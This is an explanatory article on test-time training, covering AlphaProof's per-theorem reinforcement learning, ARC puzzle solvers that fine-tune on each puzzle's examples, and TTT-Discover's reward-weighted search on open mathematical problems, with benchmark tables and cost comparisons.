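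5. When AlphaProof proves the target, the matchmaker stops assigning the target and its variants.

The settings differ a little from the main run, where the search budget started at 250 simulations and rose by only 17% with each failure. The specialist therefore moves to long searches much sooner. A quarter of its training examples come from Mathlib and the main run, whereas the generalist took 10% from Mathlib. The larger share is probably meant to stop the network from losing general skills while it trains on a narrow set of problems.

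AlphaProof uses the same search rule, reward and training loop for every theorem. The variants of the theorem determine what the specialist becomes good at.

For the benchmark tests, however, DeepMind trained the network on one shared pool of many competition problems and all their variants. Some of what the network learned from one problem's variants may have helped it with another problem, so the benchmark scores don't show how well AlphaProof would do if it trained on each theorem separately.

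### What the extra training achieved

The two main benchmarks were formal-imo, with 258 past non-geometry Olympiad problems, and PutnamBench-test, with 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The team kept the benchmark problems out of AlphaProof's Lean training data and removed similar problems from the set it translated. The compute figures are averages over all problems in a benchmark.

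| Method | Compute per problem | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, frozen network | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search, frozen network | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof's test-time RL | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof's test-time RL | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The generalist was already strong compared with earlier systems. The best of those in the comparison, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 5.3% of the same Putnam problems. AlphaProof's test-time RL then added about 15 percentage points on formal-imo and 17 on PutnamBench-test to the long search's results.

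The gains varied widely by subject. Hubert and colleagues give this breakdown for formal-imo:

| Method and compute per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

In number theory, a longer search with the frozen network raised the score by 23 points, more than the later training did. In algebra, most of the improvement came from training. In combinatorics, neither helped much, and with the full 500 TPU-days AlphaProof solved only about five more of the 77 problems than with the long search.

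One likely reason is that combinatorics is hard to express in Lean. The translator that produced AlphaProof's practice problems correctly formalized 81% of representative Olympiad problems in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. A generalist network trained on fewer good problems in a subject will solve fewer variants, which leaves the specialist with less to learn from.

The linear algebra results are the best sign that training can do something that search does not. On the 18 linear algebra problems in PutnamBench-test, giving the frozen network 360 times as much search, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, raised the score only from 16.5% to 16.7%. AlphaProof's test-time RL raised it to 38.9%, although that is a gain of only about four problems. In geometry, the score was slightly lower after the full training (35.0%) than with the long search (39.5%), but the difference is about one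 of the 20 problems and could easily be chance.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind also tested AlphaProof on the 2024 Olympiad problems. These could not have been in its training, because the team stopped the main run and fixed all the settings before the organisers released the problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Problem 5, on combinatorics, took them more than a day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator got Problems 1, 2 and 6 right.

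Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof, and a proof in Lean needs a definite statement. The team had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate 500 candidate answers for each problem. AlphaProof then tried for up to ten minutes to disprove each one. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

The difference probably comes from the form of the question. Problem 6 defines a class of functions *f* on the rational numbers and asks for the smallest *c* such that f(r) + f(−r) never takes more than *c* different values. The answer is 2. To refute a guess of 3, a prover must show that a smaller bound always works, which is most of the original problem. To refute a guess of 1, it must find an unusual function for which the sum takes two values, such as the function that subtracts the fractional part of a number from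 its whole part. The sum is then 0 for whole numbers and −2 for all others.

AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days of test-time RL on each. Only five of the 609 contestants solved Problem 6. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two mathematicians gave the four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Google DeepMind noted that human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

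The three successes at the contest are good evidence that the method can find difficult proofs of new problems. They are weaker evidence of how much the weight updates contributed, because there was no comparison run in which the frozen network had the same two or three days.

### The cost, and the missing comparison

The full version of AlphaProof's test-time RL used 500 TPU-days per problem, 1,000 times as much compute as the 12-TPU-hour search. For the 258 problems in the formal-imo benchmark, that totals about 129,000 TPU-days, about 60% more than the main training run that produced the generalist model.

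DeepMind later priced 27.5 TPU-hours at about $60. At that rate, the long search costs about $26 per problem and the full training about $26,000.

Most of the gain on formal-imo came early. With the first 50 TPU-days of training per problem, AlphaProof solved about 26 more problems than with the long search, using roughly 500 TPU-days for each additional solution. The next 450 TPU-days per problem added about 11 solutions, at roughly 10,000 TPU-days each. On PutnamBench-test, the later training added more solutions than the early training, about 20 compared with about 12. The hardest problems probably received much more compute than the average, because the matchmaker stops work on a target once AlphaProof has proved it.

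Hubert and colleagues say that the method often finds solutions that are "intractable through scaling up the tree search alone." Their benchmark results do not establish this, because the longest search used 12 TPU-hours and the shortest training run used 100 times as much. A fair test would run the search with the frozen network for the same 50 or 500 TPU-days.

By a rough extrapolation, AlphaProof's test-time RL and a longer search look about equally effective for the same compute. Search gained a little over four percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute between 2 TPU-minutes and 12 TPU-hours. At that rate, 50 TPU-days of search would solve about 52% of formal-imo and 48% of PutnamBench-test, compared with the 53.9% and 45.5% that test-time RL actually solved. At 500 TPU-days, search would solve about 56% and 53%, compared with actual scores of 58.3% and 56.1% for test-time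 RL.

The projection may well overestimate what search would achieve, since search tends to slow down as it runs out of promising lines. The linear algebra scores suggest that it had already stalled in at least one subject. But the comparison is close enough that the large gains in the results table are not good evidence that weight updates work better than search.

Gemini proposes lemmas and breaks problems into parts, so the variants contain mathematical ideas that the frozen network never receives. Some of the improvement might come from those ideas, in which case a frozen network might also do better if it had the same lemmas during its search. The comparison with plain tree search cannot separate the effect of these ideas from the effect of training.

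It is also unclear how consistent the method is between runs. In Wieser's (2025) thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a reader asked why one of the paper's charts marks Problem 2 from 2024 as unsolved when the paper includes AlphaProof's proof of it. No one had replied when the archive was last updated, two days later. If the chart is right, the benchmark run may have failed on a theorem that the contest run had proved.

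### Do later provers still train on the target?

Harmonic's Aristotle also retrains on the problem it is trying to solve. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with a model of more than 200 billion parameters. Aristotle practises on lemmas from its own informal proof and, unlike AlphaProof, has no separate stage for generating variants. The lemmas are steps in a possible proof of the target, whereas many of AlphaProof's variants are related theorems that no proof of the target would need.

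Aristotle can also learn from an unsuccessful search. According to *Aristotle*, the system's ordinary training treats the proof of any subgoal as the proof of a separate theorem. Its value function also learns from states that the search disproved or could not prove after a lot of effort. If retraining during a contest follows the same rules, a failed attempt at the target theorem can still provide training data, as long as part of it succeeded.

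The Harmonic Team report that retraining sped up work on the lemmas during the Olympiad, and that lemmas from one proposed proof helped with lemmas from another. They combined retraining with a larger model, many parallel attempts and repeated revision of the lemmas. They describe the gains only qualitatively, so their report is evidence that retraining helps but doesn't show how much of the gold-medal result depended on it.

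DeepMind has moved away from test-time RL in its more recent work. Its 2025 Olympiad entry was a version of Gemini that wrote proofs in ordinary language. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) presents AlphaProof Nexus, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes and revises Lean proofs and can send subgoals to AlphaProof. The team kept AlphaProof's test-time RL off to leave more compute for the language model, and each call to AlphaProof typically got only 400 simulations.

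AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. When Tsoukalas and colleagues retested those nine, AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of them. A simple agent that used only Gemini and feedback from Lean solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. The team chose these problems because the full system had already solved them, so they were not a neutral sample. No one tried AlphaProof's test-time RL on them, but running it for the full 500 TPU-days would have cost about $26,000 per problem, or over $9 million for all 353.

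DeepMind's researchers also ran AlphaProof without test-time RL in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of research-level statements in Lean. On a fixed set of 100 statements, mostly solved research problems and checks on definitions, it proved 43.1% with 1,000 simulations and 48.7% with 16,000. A development version of AlphaProof Nexus proved 66%. More search with a frozen network again raised the share proved, by about as much per tenfold increase in search as in the *Nature* results.

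AlphaProof's benchmark scores are now well behind the best. After hundreds of TPU-days of training per problem, it solved just over half of its held-out PutnamBench problems. In November 2026, *Eureka* reported that a service built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general open-weight language model with no task-specific training, had proved 670 of the benchmark's 672 problems without updating the model's weights. Part of that lead may come from exposure to published solutions, a risk that *Formal Conjectures* raises for benchmarks of this kind.

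## Why does fine-tuning on a puzzle's own examples help?

AlphaProof needs a language model to invent its practice problems and a proof checker to mark them, but a puzzle from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, comes with solved examples to practise on. François Chollet published ARC in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The solver gets two guesses, and a guess counts only if every cell is right.

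Every puzzle follows a different rule, so it should be impossible to prepare for one in advance. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple topology, which children typically acquire before the age of four. The average person solves about 60% of the public evaluation puzzles in the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

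### One puzzle from start to finish

The made-up puzzle below is smaller than most real ones. Letters stand for red, blue, green and yellow cells, dots stand for black cells, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | `R.. / ... / ..B` | `... / ... / R.B` |
| Example 2 | `.G. / ... / ...` | `... / ... / .G.` |
| Example 3 | `... / Y.R / ...` | `... / ... / Y.R` |
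| Test | `..B / G.. / ...` | ? |

Coloured cells drop to the bottom of their column, so the answer is `... / ... / G.B`. The method that Akyürek and colleagues developed would handle the puzzle like this:

1. The program hides the output of one example and treats that example as the test. With example 3 held out, the model sees examples 1 and 2 and has to predict where the yellow and red cells end up. The three examples give three practice puzzles, and changing the order of the two visible examples makes six.
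2. The program rotates, reflects and recolours the practice puzzles. A square grid has eight orientations, which turns six puzzles into 48, and colour swaps produce many more. Akyürek and colleagues stop at 250.
3. A small adapter trains on these practice puzzles.
4. The adapted model solves the real test in several orientations, and the program turns each answer back to the original one.
5. The program submits the two most common answers and discards the adapter.

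A rotation can change the rule. After a quarter turn clockwise, example 1 becomes `..R / ... / B..` → `R.. / ... / B..`, and cells slide left instead of falling. This does no harm because the program turns every grid in the practice puzzle the same way, so the examples still all follow the same rule.

In step 4, the adapted model might mistakenly move each cell down by only one row in one orientation, which gives `... / ..B / G..`. If it gets the other three orientations right, the correct answer wins by three votes to one. Language models usually produce varied answers through random sampling, but Akyürek and colleagues found this unsuitable for grids because random choices can make a single grid internally inconsistent. Instead, they take the model's most likely answer in each orientation.

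### What a model gains from examples it can already see

The frozen model has the same three examples in its prompt, so test-time training adds no new information about the puzzle, but it still makes a big difference. Akyürek and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama models on synthetic puzzles to familiarize them with the format, then compared versions of the method on a sample of 80 evaluation puzzles. With a 1-billion-parameter model, test-time training raised the number of solved puzzles about sixfold.

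Most of that gain depends on how the program builds the practice data. Without the rotations and other transformations, the model solved 55% fewer puzzles than with the full method. It solved 38% fewer when it trained on each input-output pair without seeing the other examples, and 24% fewer when all the puzzles shared a single adapter.

These results suggest that the training helps partly by pushing the model to learn the puzzle's rule. A model can fit three output grids by memorising them, but memorised grids don't help once the program has rotated and recoloured the puzzle. The rule is the easiest thing to learn that works for all 250 versions. The held-out format also makes the training task nearly identical to the test, since in both the model reads some examples and predicts a missing output. Getting better at the training task should therefore almost always improve performance on the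 test, which was only sometimes true of predicting a photograph's rotation.

The method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the full set of 400 public evaluation puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. It reached 53.0% with a stronger model from another project, BARC, and 61.9% (62.8% in a table in the same paper) when combined with BARC's second model, which writes a program for each puzzle. That combined system scored only 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. The hidden puzzles may differ more from the training data, and the public ones may also have been in the Llama models' pretraining data.

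Before test-time training, the BARC model that predicts grids directly solved 42.2% of the puzzles that BARC's program-writing model could solve. With test-time training, it solved 73.5% of them. The adapted model seems to pick up the kind of systematic rule that the other model writes as code.

The second benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, has 27 kinds of language task, such as putting adjectives in the right order. With a task's ten examples in its prompt, the frozen model answered 50.5% of questions correctly, and test-time training raised this to 57.8%. The largest gain was in matching brackets, which follows a strict pattern. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating true-or-false expressions, which takes several steps of calculation. Practice on question-answer pairs may do little for a task where the model needs to work through intermediate steps. Akyürek and colleagues consider it an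 open question why the effect differs between tasks.

### How much of the score comes from training?

Voting over several orientations would help even a model that had never trained on the puzzle, so a score for the whole method combines the effects of voting and fine-tuning. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, measured what each part of their system added. They won the 2024 ARC Prize competition as the ARChitects.

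For each puzzle, their system starts from the same base model and trains an adapter for 64 steps. This takes an average of 51 seconds on a consumer graphics card with the larger of their two models. The table shows scores on the 400 public evaluation puzzles as they added each part of the system.

| Version of the system | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, already fine-tuned on ARC puzzles | 14.9% | 18.3% |
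| With test-time training | 40.9% | 44.5% |
| With answers from 16 transformed versions | 52.9% | 62.5% |
| With scoring across 16 more versions | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| With a search for likely answers | 61.4% | 71.6% |

Test-time training adds more than any other single step, but for the larger model the later steps together add just as much without changing the weights. The table doesn't include a model that uses those steps without test-time training, so it doesn't show how well a frozen model would do with them.

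The search in the last row builds a grid cell by cell and drops any partial grid whose probability falls below 9%. This produces about nine candidates per puzzle. The system then scores each candidate *s* for puzzle *p* by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives it in different versions of the puzzle:

score(s) = P̂(φ₁(s) | φ₁(p)) × P̂(φ₂(s) | φ₂(p)) × … × P̂(φₘ(s) | φₘ(p))

Each φ is a transformation, such as a rotation with a colour swap, and P̂ is the model's probability. If one candidate answer has probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15 in two versions of the puzzle and another has 0.5 in both, the first has the higher average (0.55 against 0.5) but the second has the higher product (0.25 against 0.14). Multiplying penalises an answer with a low probability in any version, and a correct answer should have a high probability in all of them. With the larger model, scoring answers by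 the product solved 71.6% of the puzzles, and scoring by the average solved 66.6%.

Franzen and colleagues also prove that the combined prediction is, in a standard sense, at least as close to the truth as the single versions are on average. If P is the true distribution over answers, P̄ the normalised geometric mean of the *m* predictions P̂ⱼ, and KL the usual measure of how far one distribution is from another, then

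KL(P ‖ P̄) = (1/m) · Σⱼ KL(P ‖ P̂ⱼ) + log Z

where log Z is never positive and falls further below zero the more the versions disagree.

The system cost about two cents per puzzle, not including the initial fine-tuning, which took 98 hours on a data-centre chip. OpenAI's o3, which had the highest score at the time with 82.8%, used about $17 of computation per puzzle. The same team used no test-time training when they applied their system to Sudoku, because every Sudoku has the same rules and the model could learn them in advance.

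### How the method spread

Before 2024, most ARC programs searched through combinations of hand-written operations. One of these won the first competition, in 2020, with a score of about 20%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes test-time training as the breakthrough of the 2024 competition, where it reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

Test-time training won again in 2025, on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The winning team, NVARC from the chipmaker Nvidia, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 system and relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. Its pipeline produced about 103,000 of them, so much of the improvement may have come from better preparation before the test. The third-placed team also used test-time training and scored 12.6%.

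Chollet and colleagues see test-time training as an example of a "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly uses feedback to improve a candidate program for one puzzle. The program can be a set of weights, but it can also be Python code or plain English instructions, which a frozen model can revise just as well.

### Learning a puzzle from nothing

Unlike these systems, which all start from a pretrained model, CompressARC (Liao and Gu, 2025, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*) starts each puzzle with a randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters and trains it only on that puzzle for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

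CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the whole puzzle. In the falling-cells puzzle, a description that includes the rule only has to list the inputs, because the outputs follow from them. Without the rule, it has to list every output as well. The network turns a random code *z* into a complete set of grids, including the missing one, and training minimises

L = KL( N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I) ) + cross-entropy(predicted grids, known grids)

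The first term measures how much information about this particular puzzle the code contains, where μ and Σ are the mean and spread of the distribution from which the program draws *z*. The second measures how much more information is needed to correct the network's errors in the known grids. Neither term includes the missing output, so the network fills it in according to its compact description of the other grids.

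Liao and Gu followed the training on a puzzle in which light blue lines divide the grid into boxes and each box's colour depends on its position. After 50 steps the network had copied the lines into its answer, after 200 it was filling in blobs of colour between them, and after 350 most boxes had the right colour. In the finished code, they found the positions of the lines and a table that matched four directions to four colours. In some repeats, however, the network lost one of these pieces of information early on and then usually failed.

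CompressARC had no training data beyond the puzzle, but Liao and Gu built prior knowledge into its design. Rotating or recolouring a puzzle rotates or recolours the network's answer, and its operations are suited to ARC grids. An ordinary image network trained only on each puzzle's example pairs solved 0.75% of puzzles. The comparison suggests that learning from three examples works only if a system already favours the right kinds of rule, whether through pretraining or design.

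### Small models that learn all the puzzles together

Two other small systems drew more attention. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that learned from about 1,000 puzzles and scored about 41% on ARC-AGI-1. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. TRM keeps a draft answer and working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

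The scores depend less on this looping when answering than the models' names suggest. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competition, tested HRM in August 2025. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, found that an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points of HRM. Revising drafts mattered mainly during training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that a released version of TRM scored 38.25% after its first round and 40.5% after its last. Voting over 1,000 transformed versions of each puzzle raised the score much more, from 29.25% to 40%.

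When answering, both models receive only the test input and an ID number for the puzzle, not the puzzle's examples. The ID selects a list of learned values called an embedding. Any information about the rule therefore has to come from earlier training on that puzzle's examples. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave TRM a blank or wrong ID, its score fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that the embedding works like a key that retrieves a puzzle-specific program, which the rest of the network then runs.

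HRM and TRM can solve a puzzle only if its examples were in their training data. Their developers collect all the evaluation puzzles, train a model on all their examples at once, and then run the frozen model on the test inputs.

In March 2026, the blogger mvakde showed in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that a plain transformer can do the same without recursion. The model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and training and answering the whole benchmark cost 67 cents in total. For comparison, ARC Prize's test of HRM on 100 hidden puzzles took over nine hours and cost $148.50.

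### Is this training on the test set?

Critics objected that mvakde's work amounted to training on the test, but that usually means training on the answers, which none of these systems does. ARC Prize makes the same point about HRM, whose training data included the evaluation puzzles' examples but never their test outputs. People who take the test can also study the examples. HRM scored 41% on the public set and 32% on puzzles its developers had never seen, a much smaller drop than ARC Prize would have expected from an overfitted model.

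The earlier version of the transformer, which mvakde described in December 2025 in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, learned to predict input grids as well as outputs. Critics also argued that training on the test inputs leaked information. The later version learns only from outputs, although mvakde still considers training on the inputs legitimate because every solver sees them.

The more serious objection is that these systems train on all the puzzles at once. Test-time training normally deals with one problem at a time, and a system in use can't wait for 400 problems to arrive before it solves the first. mvakde accepts this criticism and published a score of only 20% for training on each puzzle separately. The table compares scores on the public evaluation puzzles by what each system trained on.

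| System | Puzzles whose examples it trained on | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | The target puzzle only | 20% |
| mvakde's transformer | The target puzzle only | 20% |
| HRM | The 400 evaluation puzzles | 31% |
| HRM | The 400 evaluation puzzles and 560 others | 41% |
| mvakde's transformer | The evaluation puzzles and others | 44% |

Training on other puzzles as well roughly doubles the score, and for HRM the other evaluation puzzles may account for about half of that gain. This estimate is rough because ARC Prize didn't run HRM on single puzzles and only guessed that its score would match CompressARC's.

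Joint training looks like a legitimate use of the benchmark's data, but it doesn't test how well a model would do on one new puzzle that arrived alone. A 44% score from joint training measures how well the model can learn 400 rules from a small pool of related puzzles. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this difference explicit by labelling its ARC evaluation transductive, meaning that the system adapts to the test items it must answer. CompressARC and the ARChitects' system clearly fit the definition of per-problem learning used here, while HRM and TRM fit it only in the loose sense of adapting to a whole test set.

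Akyürek and colleagues' language model instead scored lower with joint training, in which the puzzles shared one adapter. The researchers suspect that the puzzles interfered with each other because they all look alike to the model. HRM and TRM avoid this by giving each puzzle its own embedding. They also have more to gain from other puzzles because they haven't already learned general concepts through pretraining.

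### Learning before or during the test

In *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (October 2026) tested TRM in a harder setting, pretraining it on ARC's 400 training puzzles and then adapting a fresh copy to each evaluation puzzle separately. Its best score was 37.5%, compared with 44.6% in the original joint setting, so TRM keeps most of its performance without access to the rest of the test set. Part of the drop may also come from leaving out the additional puzzles that such models usually train on.

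The main purpose of the study was to find out how training before the test trades off against training during it. Besides TRM, it used VARC, an 18-million-parameter network that treats the grids as images. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck measured each stage of training by the number of example pairs the model processes:

B = D × V × P

*D* is the number of original pairs, *V* the number of transformed versions of each, and *P* the number of times the model sees each version. For a puzzle with three pairs, 51 versions and 100 repetitions, the model sees 15,300 pairs, counting repeats. The experiments combined five pretraining budgets with four test-time budgets for each model. The table gives four of the combinations, all with 51 versions of each puzzle. Pretraining here means training on 40 million pairs.

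| | Test-time budget | No pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARC | 15,300 pairs per puzzle | 26.1% | 34.9% |
| VARC | 300,300 pairs per puzzle | 34.4% | 39.4% |
| TRM | 15,300 pairs per puzzle | 2.4% | 28.0% |
| TRM | 300,300 pairs per puzzle | 10.4% | 33.0% |

A larger test-time budget improved the score in every comparison, typically by five or six points. No other change helped as consistently. More pretraining improved TRM every time but improved VARC only half the time, and using 1,001 versions of each puzzle instead of 51 usually helped TRM but not VARC.

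For VARC, pretraining and training on each puzzle can largely replace each other. It scored about 34% with heavy training on each puzzle and no pretraining, and about 35% with pretraining and light training on each puzzle. Pretraining took nearly 11 hours on eight data-centre chips, or 86.5 chip-hours. On one such chip, light training took about two minutes per puzzle and heavy training took nearly 29. On these figures, pretraining uses less computation overall once there are about 200 puzzles, but for a single puzzle, learning everything on the spot uses far less. This partly answers the question from the workshop on local learning about whether waiting for a query takes extra computation. It does if there are many queries, because the system has to relearn the common concepts each time.

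TRM can't make the same trade. Without pretraining, its best score was 19.6%, after training on 1,001 versions of each puzzle. How much a system can learn during the test therefore depends on its design as well as its budget. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of about a point mean little. The study also covers only small models on ARC-AGI-1, and the break-even point would differ for a large language model.

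### Frozen models on the same puzzles

Frozen commercial models have since overtaken all of these systems. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 per puzzle, above NVARC's 24% in the competition, where computing power was tightly limited. Chollet and colleagues report that the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 54%, at $31 per puzzle, with a program that has the model check and revise its answers. By March 2026, the best results in the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) were 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, from a system that combines several models. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures are a minimum for what is possible in late 2026.

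It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from reasoning about an unfamiliar rule. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green, as it is in ARC's colour scheme. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, though they can't say how much this raised its scores. By Bottou's trade-off, a model that has already practised on thousands of similar puzzles has less to learn from three examples.

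ARC-AGI-3, introduced in 2026, replaces the grid pairs with interactive environments. Chollet and colleagues designed it to test whether a system can explore, plan, remember, and work out the goal for itself. The environments come with no solved examples, so a system can't train by leaving one out and has to collect its own data by acting.

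## How is a model trained on a single open research problem?

A system that trains on an open research problem also has to learn from its own attempts. This is easiest when a program can score each attempt, because the system can then tell a bad attempt from a slightly better one. Wagner (2021), in *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks*, used scores to look for counterexamples to conjectures about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. If a conjecture claims that some quantity never falls below a bound, that quantity can serve as the score, and any graph with a score below the bound refutes the conjecture.

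Wagner trained a network from scratch for each conjecture. The network builds a graph by going through the possible lines between points one at a time and giving a probability for including each. *Reinforcement learning for graph theory, I. Reimplementation of Wagner's approach* (2024) describes a loop in which the network builds a batch of graphs, then trains to imitate the choices behind the highest-scoring ones. According to *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023), the loop eventually found a counterexample with 19 points. A graph of that size has 171 possible lines, which allows about 3 × 10⁵¹ combinations.

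### AlphaEvolve's frozen models

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models that can already write programs, and it keeps their weights frozen. A person supplies a scoring program, a first solution to improve, and a description of the problem with some hints. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve takes several earlier programs from its store and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
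2. A Gemini model proposes edits to one of them.
3. The scoring program runs the edited version and scores the result.
4. The new program goes into the store, which favours programs that score well or differ from the others.

The prompts improve as the store fills with better programs, but the models' weights do not change. TTT-Discover, from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, keeps a similar store and also trains the model on its own attempts.

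### Turning a problem into a score

Paul Erdős posed one of the test problems in 1955. A solution splits the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B. The count for a difference *k* is the number of pairs, with one number from A and one from B, where the first minus the second is *k*. The goal is to choose A and B so that the largest count is as small as possible.

With the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, so its largest count is 2. The split {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces four different differences, so its largest count is 1. For large *n*, the best possible result is about *c* times *n*, where *c* is a constant whose exact value is unknown. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians had proved that *c* lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927.

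A step function can prove a smaller upper bound on *c* without an actual split of a huge set of numbers. It is a list of values that specify what share of the numbers in each stretch of the range goes into A. Every valid step function proves an upper bound, which a short program can calculate.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe each problem as an environment with four parts. For the Erdős problem, they are:

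- The state *s* is a step function.
- The action *a* is the model's reasoning, followed by a Python program that builds a new step function or improves *s*.
- The transition runs the program, which produces the next state.
- The reward R is 1 divided by the proven bound, or zero if the function is invalid or the program takes too long.

The model writes optimization programs, so it doesn't have to write out hundreds of values itself. Each program can start from a function that earlier programs have improved. For a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip, the state is the kernel's code and the reward is 1 divided by its running time.

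### Choosing a starting point

TTT-Discover keeps up to 1,000 of its best solutions in a buffer. To choose which ones to build on, it uses a version of PUCT, the family of rules that guides tree search in AlphaZero. It favours the solutions with the highest value of

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward that any attempt starting from *s* has earned, or the reward of *s* itself if the system has not started from it yet. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the buffer. The count n(s) is the number of times the system has started from *s* or one of its descendants, and T is the total number of starts. The constant *c* sets how strongly the rule favours solutions that the system has rarely built on. The system scales *c* to the range of rewards in the buffer.

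TTT-Discover uses the maximum result for Q because one success is enough, whereas AlphaZero uses the average because it has to choose moves that work reliably against an opponent. If three attempts starting from one solution score 0, 0 and 0.9, and three starting from another all score 0.5, the first solution is the more promising place to continue because it has produced the better result, even though its average is lower.

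The buffer could still fill up with near-copies of one early success. To prevent this, TTT-Discover keeps only the two best results each time it builds on a solution, and it never uses a solution and one of its descendants as starting points in the same step.

### Rewarding the best attempt instead of the average

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to earn a high reward on average. This suits a model that will do the same task many times, but a research problem needs only one excellent answer. A model that writes a decent kernel every time earns a higher average reward than one that fails 99 times out of 100 and then breaks the record, but only the second model makes a discovery.

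Average reward also gives little credit for breakthroughs. If the fastest known kernel takes 2,000 microseconds, getting down to 1,900 might require a new idea, but it raises the reward by only about 5%. TTT-Discover therefore maximises an entropic objective:

J(θ) = E_s [ log E_a [ exp( β · R(s,a) ) ] ]

E_a is an average over the model's attempts from one starting point, and E_s is an average over starting points. The exponential makes high rewards count for much more than slightly lower ones, and β controls how much more. The objective approaches the maximum reward as β grows, while maximising the objective becomes equivalent to maximising the average reward as β shrinks towards zero.

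During training, each attempt gets a weight:

w(a) = exp( β · R(s,a) ) / E_a [ exp( β · R(s,a) ) ]

The weights average 1. Training makes an attempt more likely if its weight w is above 1 and less likely if w is below 1, so w − 1 is the attempt's advantage. Suppose four attempts score 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.05, and β is 60. The best attempt then counts e³, or about 20, times as much as each of the others. Its weight is about 3.48, and the others get about 0.17 each. The advantages are therefore 2.48 for the best attempt and −0.83 for the rest. The usual method of subtracting the mean score, 1.0125, would give advantages of only 0.0375 and −0.0125.

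In this example the two methods differ only in scale. Both give the best attempt an advantage three times the size of the others', so a higher learning rate would have much the same effect as the entropic weights. A more important difference appears when one of the attempts fails:

| Score | Score minus the mean | Entropic weight minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.76 | −1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.24 | −0.82 |
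| 1.00 | 0.24 | −0.82 |
| 1.05 | 0.29 | 2.64 |

With ordinary advantages, the failure lowers the mean reward so much that training encourages the two average attempts almost as strongly as the best one. The entropic objective instead discourages the average attempts nearly as strongly as the failure. Since many attempts at a hard problem fail, ordinary training would mostly teach the model to avoid failing.

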